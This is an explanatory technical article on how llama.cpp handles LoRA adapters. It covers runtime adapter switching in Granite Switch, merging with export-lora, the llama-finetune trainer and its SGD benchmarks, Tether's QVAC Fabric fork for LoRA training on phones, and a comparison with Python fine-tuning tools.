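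Granite Switch builds the adapters into the model file, and a control token in the text selects one of them. The *Granite Switch* README describes its use in multi-step pipelines, where ordinary LoRA would require a new cache for each step. llama.cpp added support for these models in August 2026 with *model : Granite-Switch Architecture* (pull request 25107). It stacks the adapters' matrices with an adapter of zeros, which leaves the base model unchanged, and chooses one adapter for each token. The 3-billion-parameter model has 13 places in its stack, so it should have 12 real adapters.

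The first version kept the number of the current adapter in a single variable, so one user's choice could leak into another user's request. The final version finds the number with a small extra attention step, whose data are in each request's own part of the cache. A control token has a score of +15 and a value equal to its adapter's number, while every other token has a score of −15 and a value of 0. After one control token and n ordinary tokens, the softmax gives the control token a weight of

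$$\frac{e^{15}}{e^{15}+n e^{-15}}=\frac{1}{1+n e^{-30}}$$

Even with 100,000 ordinary tokens, this is about 0.99999999, so the weighted average of the values is almost exactly the adapter's number, and rounding removes the error. Before any control token appears, all the values are 0, which selects the adapter of zeros.

This method works for only one switch per sequence. If a text had control tokens for adapters 3 and 5, both would get the same weight and the average would point to adapter 4. The model also can't return to its unadapted state, because every later token still attends to the control token. A chat program therefore has to start a new sequence for each turn, or the adapter would stay on in later turns.

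### Merging an adapter permanently

The *export-lora* tool merges one or more adapters into a model and saves the result as an ordinary GGUF file. The September 2023 version read the old adapter format. In July 2024, *examples : Fix `llama-export-lora` example* replaced nearly all of the tool's code so that it could read the new format.

The rewritten tool goes through the base model one tensor at a time. If a tensor has no adapter, the tool copies it unchanged. Otherwise it computes

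$$W'=W+\sum_i s_iB_iA_i$$

with the same scales as at runtime, and writes the result in 16-bit form, or in 32-bit form if the base tensor was already in 32 bits. It rejects an adapter for a different architecture and does not accept models split over several files. If several adapters change different sets of tensors, the user has to merge them one by one. A separate fix for quantized base models followed on 25 July (pull request 8687), and in build 8064, from 2026, *export-lora* still had `ggml-lora-merged-f16.gguf` as its default output name.

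Merging an adapter into a 4-bit model can therefore make the file up to four times as large. The user can quantize it again, but this brings back the rounding problem of 2023. In the earlier example, the 4-bit model's 0.10 becomes 0.12 in the merged file and 0.10 again after quantization. Merging into the original 16-bit model and quantizing once gives 0.15, much closer to the intended 0.14.

Herman5555 (2023) asked in *How to use a LoRA* for the easiest way to use an adapter with a quantized model. gustrd recommended merging it before converting the model to GGUF, for the "best quality and compatibility". When they wrote, in November 2023, llama.cpp still rounded the adapter together with the base weights, so the advice on quality made sense. Since the 2024 rewrite, loading the adapter separately avoids this rounding, so merging before quantization no longer has the same advantage.

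Merging is still the better choice for a model that always uses the same adapter, especially if people will run it in programs that cannot load adapters. It also avoids a small amount of extra arithmetic for every token. For a collection of adapters, keeping them in separate files saves space. Ten merged 4-bit versions of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 35 GB, while one base model and ten of the 80 MB adapters described above would take 4.3 GB.

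## How does the trainer added in 2025 compare with forks and Python tools?

In ggml issue 1025, JohannesGaessler planned a new trainer that would rely on ggml-opt. This part of ggml holds training data, adds a loss and a backward pass to a model's graph, and updates the weights.

At the time, ggml-opt suited image classifiers, where a program can define the graph once and reuse it for every input. llama.cpp rebuilds its graph for each batch, and the graph also has to work with the key-value cache, so JohannesGaessler wanted ggml-opt to accept a new graph at every step. The gradients and AdamW's averages have to carry over from one graph to the next, which should be fairly easy if each new graph has the same operations in the same order.

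The plan would also let ggml-opt store each correct answer as a single number instead of a row with one entry per vocabulary token. The 2023 trainers also wasted memory on such rows.

### One graph for running and training

Gerganov approved the result, *llama/ggml* (pull request 10544), on 12 May 2025, and JohannesGaessler merged it. The new program, llama-finetune, turns a text file into tokens and cuts them into windows as long as the context, each starting half a window after the previous one. With a context of 512, the first window has tokens 1 to 512 as its input and tokens 2 to 513 as the correct answers, and the second window starts at token 257. The program keeps the last 5% of the windows for validation, which means testing the model on text it isn't being trained on.

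The function `llama_opt_epoch` then makes one pass, or epoch, through all the windows. For each training window, llama.cpp builds its usual inference graph, and ggml-opt adds the loss and the backward pass, runs everything and updates the weights. For the validation windows, ggml-opt runs only the forward pass.

llama-finetune does full fine-tuning. Its filter for trainable weights lets everything through, and at the end it saves a complete new model. This rules out quantized models, since rounding would erase small updates. Even 16-bit numbers are a problem, because the backward operation OUT_PROD lacks support for them. The program also treats its input as plain text. If the file contains chats, the model learns to predict the user's questions as well as the answers.

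The README describes the trainer as "technically functional (for FP32 models and limited hardware setups)" and "very much WIP", and this text was unchanged in a 2026 build of llama.cpp. Stories 260K, a toy model with 260,000 parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.24 billion, "seem to work" with 24 GB of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the larger model needs 19.8 GB before activations, so 24 GB is about right. The README recommends compiling llama.cpp without any GPU backend for training on a CPU, and putting as many layers as possible on the GPU for training on an NVIDIA card.

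The README's only demonstration trains Llama 3.2 1B on the test portion of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measures perplexity on the same text before and after. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, which training is meant to lower, so it should fall. This checks that the gradients point in the right direction, but it doesn't test whether the model has learned anything useful about other text.

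### Llama 3.2 1B with SGD

The first version had a fixed learning rate and AdamW as its only optimizer. graehl made the learning rate adjustable and added SGD in *finetune* (pull request 13873). JohannesGaessler welcomed the options but thought people serious about training should write their own program instead of using a command-line tool.

graehl trained Llama 3.2 1B on 100 lines of Wikipedia. AdamW took 19 GB of GPU memory and 55 seconds per epoch, and SGD took 11 GB and 41 seconds. The bytes-per-parameter rule gives 19.8 GB and 9.9 GB, plus activations. So the totals are roughly right, but SGD saved 8 GB, not the 9.9 GB that AdamW's averages should take for the whole model.

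The figures would fit better if the trainer left the vocabulary table frozen. That table has 263 million parameters, which leaves 973 million to train. AdamW's averages for these take 7.8 GB, close to the observed saving. The rule then gives 16.6 GB for AdamW and 8.8 GB for SGD, leaving a little over 2 GB for activations in each case.

SGD's lower memory use also allowed longer windows on the same GPU. graehl posted one log for each optimizer at the longest context that fitted:

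| | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Context (tokens) | 512 | 1,728 |
| Training windows | 140 | 39 |
| Training accuracy | 99.52% | 99.96% |
| Validation windows | 8 | 3 |
| Validation accuracy | 41.46% | 48.01% |
| Validation loss | 4.77 | 5.11 |

Accuracy here is the share of tokens for which the model's first choice was correct. No model can correctly predict 99.5% of an unfamiliar encyclopedia article, so both models must have memorized the training text, which was only about 38,500 tokens long, or one token for every 32,000 or so parameters. On the validation text, accuracy fell by more than half. A loss of 4.77 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.8% for the correct token, so the model was often confident and wrong. The logs don't include the original model's accuracy, and training may even have made the model worse on new text. graehl noticed that validation accuracy drops if training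 goes on long enough.

graehl called SGD "superior" and pointed to its validation result. But the two runs used different validation passages, and the SGD model could look back over more text for most of its predictions. The overlapping windows cause a bigger problem. The first half of the first validation window is also the second half of the last training window, so the model has already seen the answers. This affects 256 of the 4,096 validation predictions for AdamW, or one in 16, but 864 of 5,184 for SGD, or one in six. If both models got all of these right, their accuracies on the unseen text were

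$$\frac{0.4146-\tfrac{1}{16}}{\tfrac{15}{16}}\approx 0.376,\qquad \frac{0.4801-\tfrac{1}{6}}{\tfrac{5}{6}}\approx 0.376$$

Such close agreement is partly luck, but the overlap is large enough to explain SGD's whole advantage.

### Does it still run?

Shortly before merging the SGD code on 14 August 2025, JohannesGaessler wrote in the *finetune* discussion that training Llama 3.2 1B was "currently not working", for a reason unrelated to graehl's changes. Llama 3.2 1B is the larger of the two models that the README recommends.

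In December, a user reported in issue 18499 that llama-finetune crashed on a Samsung phone with a model of only 17 million parameters. The program stopped while building the backward pass. The graph contained an operation whose result shared memory with another tensor, and ggml allows this in the backward pass for only five kinds of operation, such as copying and transposing. The log doesn't include the operation's name, but it could be one that writes new keys and values directly into the cache. A lack of memory can't have caused the crash, because the model needed about 280 MB plus activations and the phone had 8 GB.

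Because llama-finetune shares the inference graph, it gets the current version automatically, unlike the 2023 trainers. But as the crash shows, a change that is harmless for inference can break the backward pass.

A contributor proposed a fix in April 2026 (pull request 21924). Issue 18499 was still open that spring, labeled "help wanted". ggml-opt itself continued to receive fixes. For example, llama.cpp pull request 21592 fixed a memory leak of about 900 KB per training session, found in a program outside llama.cpp that uses ggml-opt to train graph neural networks.

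Upstream llama.cpp does not seem to support LoRA training yet. In the 2026 source, its trainer can load an adapter along with the model, but it trains and saves the ordinary weights. Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026), from 4 December, lists the highlights of version 1.1.1 as new models, a newer ggml and changes to the programming interface and batching.

### Tether's fork

By then, the cryptocurrency company Tether had added LoRA training to QVAC Fabric, its fork of llama.cpp. Tether's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025) introduced the fork. It still uses `llama_opt_epoch`, but its filter selects only the adapters' matrices for training and keeps the base model frozen. The base model can be in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and the result is a GGUF adapter that llama.cpp can load. The adapters in Tether's *QVAC Cross-Platform LoRA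 Adapters* range from 20.5 MB for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to about 60 MB for models with 4 billion.

Much of Tether's work went into writing backward operations that GPUs lacked, for both Vulkan and Apple's Metal. These include a version of OUT_PROD that works with quantized weights. For Google's Gemma models, Tether also had to add the backward rule for GEGLU, a relative of SwiGLU.

Phones with Qualcomm's Adreno 830 GPU crashed on large matrices. Tether traced this to an undocumented limit in the graphics driver, which allows a single operation only 128 MiB for its inputs and outputs together. The scores for 512 positions and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens alone take 311 MB. The fork therefore splits large multiplications into tiles that fit and then combines the results.

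The fork can also train on answers only. Each token t gets a mask value m, which is 1 in the assistant's replies and 0 elsewhere, and the loss in its usual form becomes

$$L=-\frac{\sum_t m_t\log p_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The model still reads the question, but gets no penalty for failing to predict it. If a reply has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04, whatever the probabilities in the question were.

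Tether timed the training of Qwen3-1.7B, an 8-bit model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 297 biomedical questions and answers with about 18,000 tokens in total:

| GPU | One epoch | Eight epochs |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 5.5 min | 45 min |
| AMD 7900 XTX | 13 min | 1.7 h |
| Intel Arc A770 | 20 min | 2.7 h |
| Apple M3 Pro | 40 min | 5.3 h |
| Adreno 830 (phone) | 1 h 40 min | 13 h |
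| Mali G715 (phone) | 7 h 40 min | 61 h |

A phone can evidently do the job overnight or over a long weekend. But even the RTX 4090 processed only about 55 tokens per second, which is very slow for such a powerful card. Padding may be part of the reason. The examples average 61 tokens, and if the program pads each one to 512 tokens, as Tether did in later experiments, 88% of the positions are padding.

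Tether then compared the trained model with one trained in PyTorch. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the fork's answers 45–48% of the time and PyTorch's 52–55%. Accuracy on the biomedical questions was 79–94% for the fork and 78–86% for PyTorch. Tether concluded that quality was nearly equal, which is plausible because both programs should compute the same gradients. But fewer than 300 examples were available for training and testing combined, so a few questions can change the accuracy by several points, and the published ranges are too wide to reveal a small defect.

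In its article, Tether incorrectly describes upstream llama.cpp's fine-tuning as "limited to the CPU". The README has had instructions for NVIDIA GPUs since May 2025, and graehl's runs that summer used a GPU. Tether is right that upstream offers only full fine-tuning on raw text, and the upstream trainer does not work on phone or Apple GPUs.

A second release, Tether's *LoRA Fine-Tuning BitNet b1.58 LLMs on Heterogeneous Edge GPUs via QVAC Fabric* (2026), added support for BitNet, a type of model from Microsoft whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. On the same biomedical data, fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model took 1 hour 18 minutes on a Samsung S25 and 1 hour 45 minutes on an iPhone 16. Tether also reports training a 13-billion-parameter model on the iPhone, with a memory use of 2,789 MB. At 1.69 bits per weight, the weights alone take about 2,750 MB, so the figure probably leaves out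 the activations and optimizer data that training needs.

On a Google Pixel 9, one epoch with a 2.7-billion-parameter model took 1,570 minutes in the most compact format (1.69 bits per weight), compared with 304 minutes at 2.06 bits.

Tether planned to offer its code to upstream, but its *qvac-fabric-llm.cpp* README still lists LoRA training as "exclusive" to the fork. The README lists Qwen3, Gemma 3 and BitNet as the models supported for training, while QVAC's *Fine-tuning* documentation claims support for any text model that llama.cpp can run. The README's list is safer to rely on, because one missing backward rule is enough to stop a model from training.

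*MobileFineTuner*, from Duke Kunshan University, does full and LoRA fine-tuning on phones with its own software. The *Bonsai-27B packed-Q1 native LoRA training release* used a modified llama.cpp to train an adapter on a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 3.8 GB. Validation loss rose by 0.00001, so the release shows that the program runs, but not that the model learned anything.

### Python tools

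Among the Python tools, Hugging Face's PEFT lets the user set the rank, α and the layers to adapt. LLaMA Factory supports full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA for many model families, with base models in 2 to 8 bits. Unsloth replaces parts of the computation with faster GPU code. Modular says this doubles training speed and cuts memory use by up to 80%, but doesn't name the model or the baseline.

| | llama-finetune | QVAC Fabric | PEFT, LLaMA Factory | Unsloth |
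|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Full | LoRA, full | Full, LoRA, QLoRA | Full, LoRA, QLoRA |
| Quantized base | No | 8-bit, 4-bit, BitNet | 2 to 8 bits | 4-bit; GGUF in beta |
| Models | Llama 3.2 1B, Stories 260K | Qwen3, Gemma 3, BitNet | Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and others | Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Phi and others |
| Hardware | CPU, NVIDIA | CPU and most GPUs, including phones | Mainly NVIDIA, also AMD | Mainly NVIDIA |
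| Memory | Llama 3.2 1B: 19 GB (AdamW), 11 GB (SGD) | BitNet 13B: 2.8 GB, probably without training data | LLaMA 7B in 4 bits: about 5.6 GB plus optimizer | Up to 80% less than an unstated baseline |
| Training data | Plain text | Plain text, chats | Text, chats, ranked answers | Chats, custom formats |

The 5.6 GB comes from the memory breakdown in the QLoRA paper. A 7-billion-parameter model in Python can therefore need about half the memory that llama-finetune uses, even with SGD, for a model one-sixth the size. Speeds are harder to compare because no two of these tools have published times for the same model, context and hardware. Tether's PyTorch comparison covers only quality, and graehl's GPU is unnamed.

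Most people therefore train in Python and use llama.cpp afterwards. In *Fine-Tune LLMs Faster with Unsloth on GPU Cloud*, Mills (2026) shows how to rent an NVIDIA L40, load Qwen2.5-0.5B in 4 bits, train it on 1,024 instructions and save the adapter. The user can then convert the adapter to GGUF and load it beside the base model. SitePoint instead recommends merging the adapter into the model and exporting the whole model. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes a mental health app whose developers merged each adapter before quantization, converted the Qwen2 model to GGUF and ran it with llama.cpp on Android phones and iPhones.

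This route has a small flaw, because QLoRA trains the adapter against one 4-bit version of the weights and llama.cpp runs it with another. If a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.13 in the training format and 0.10 in GGUF, the adapter has learned to compensate for the wrong rounding error. Tether's fork avoids the mismatch by training on the GGUF file itself. A test version of Unsloth has also been able to do this since 4 December 2026 (Local Model Watch, *Unsloth v0.1.927-beta公開*, 2026).
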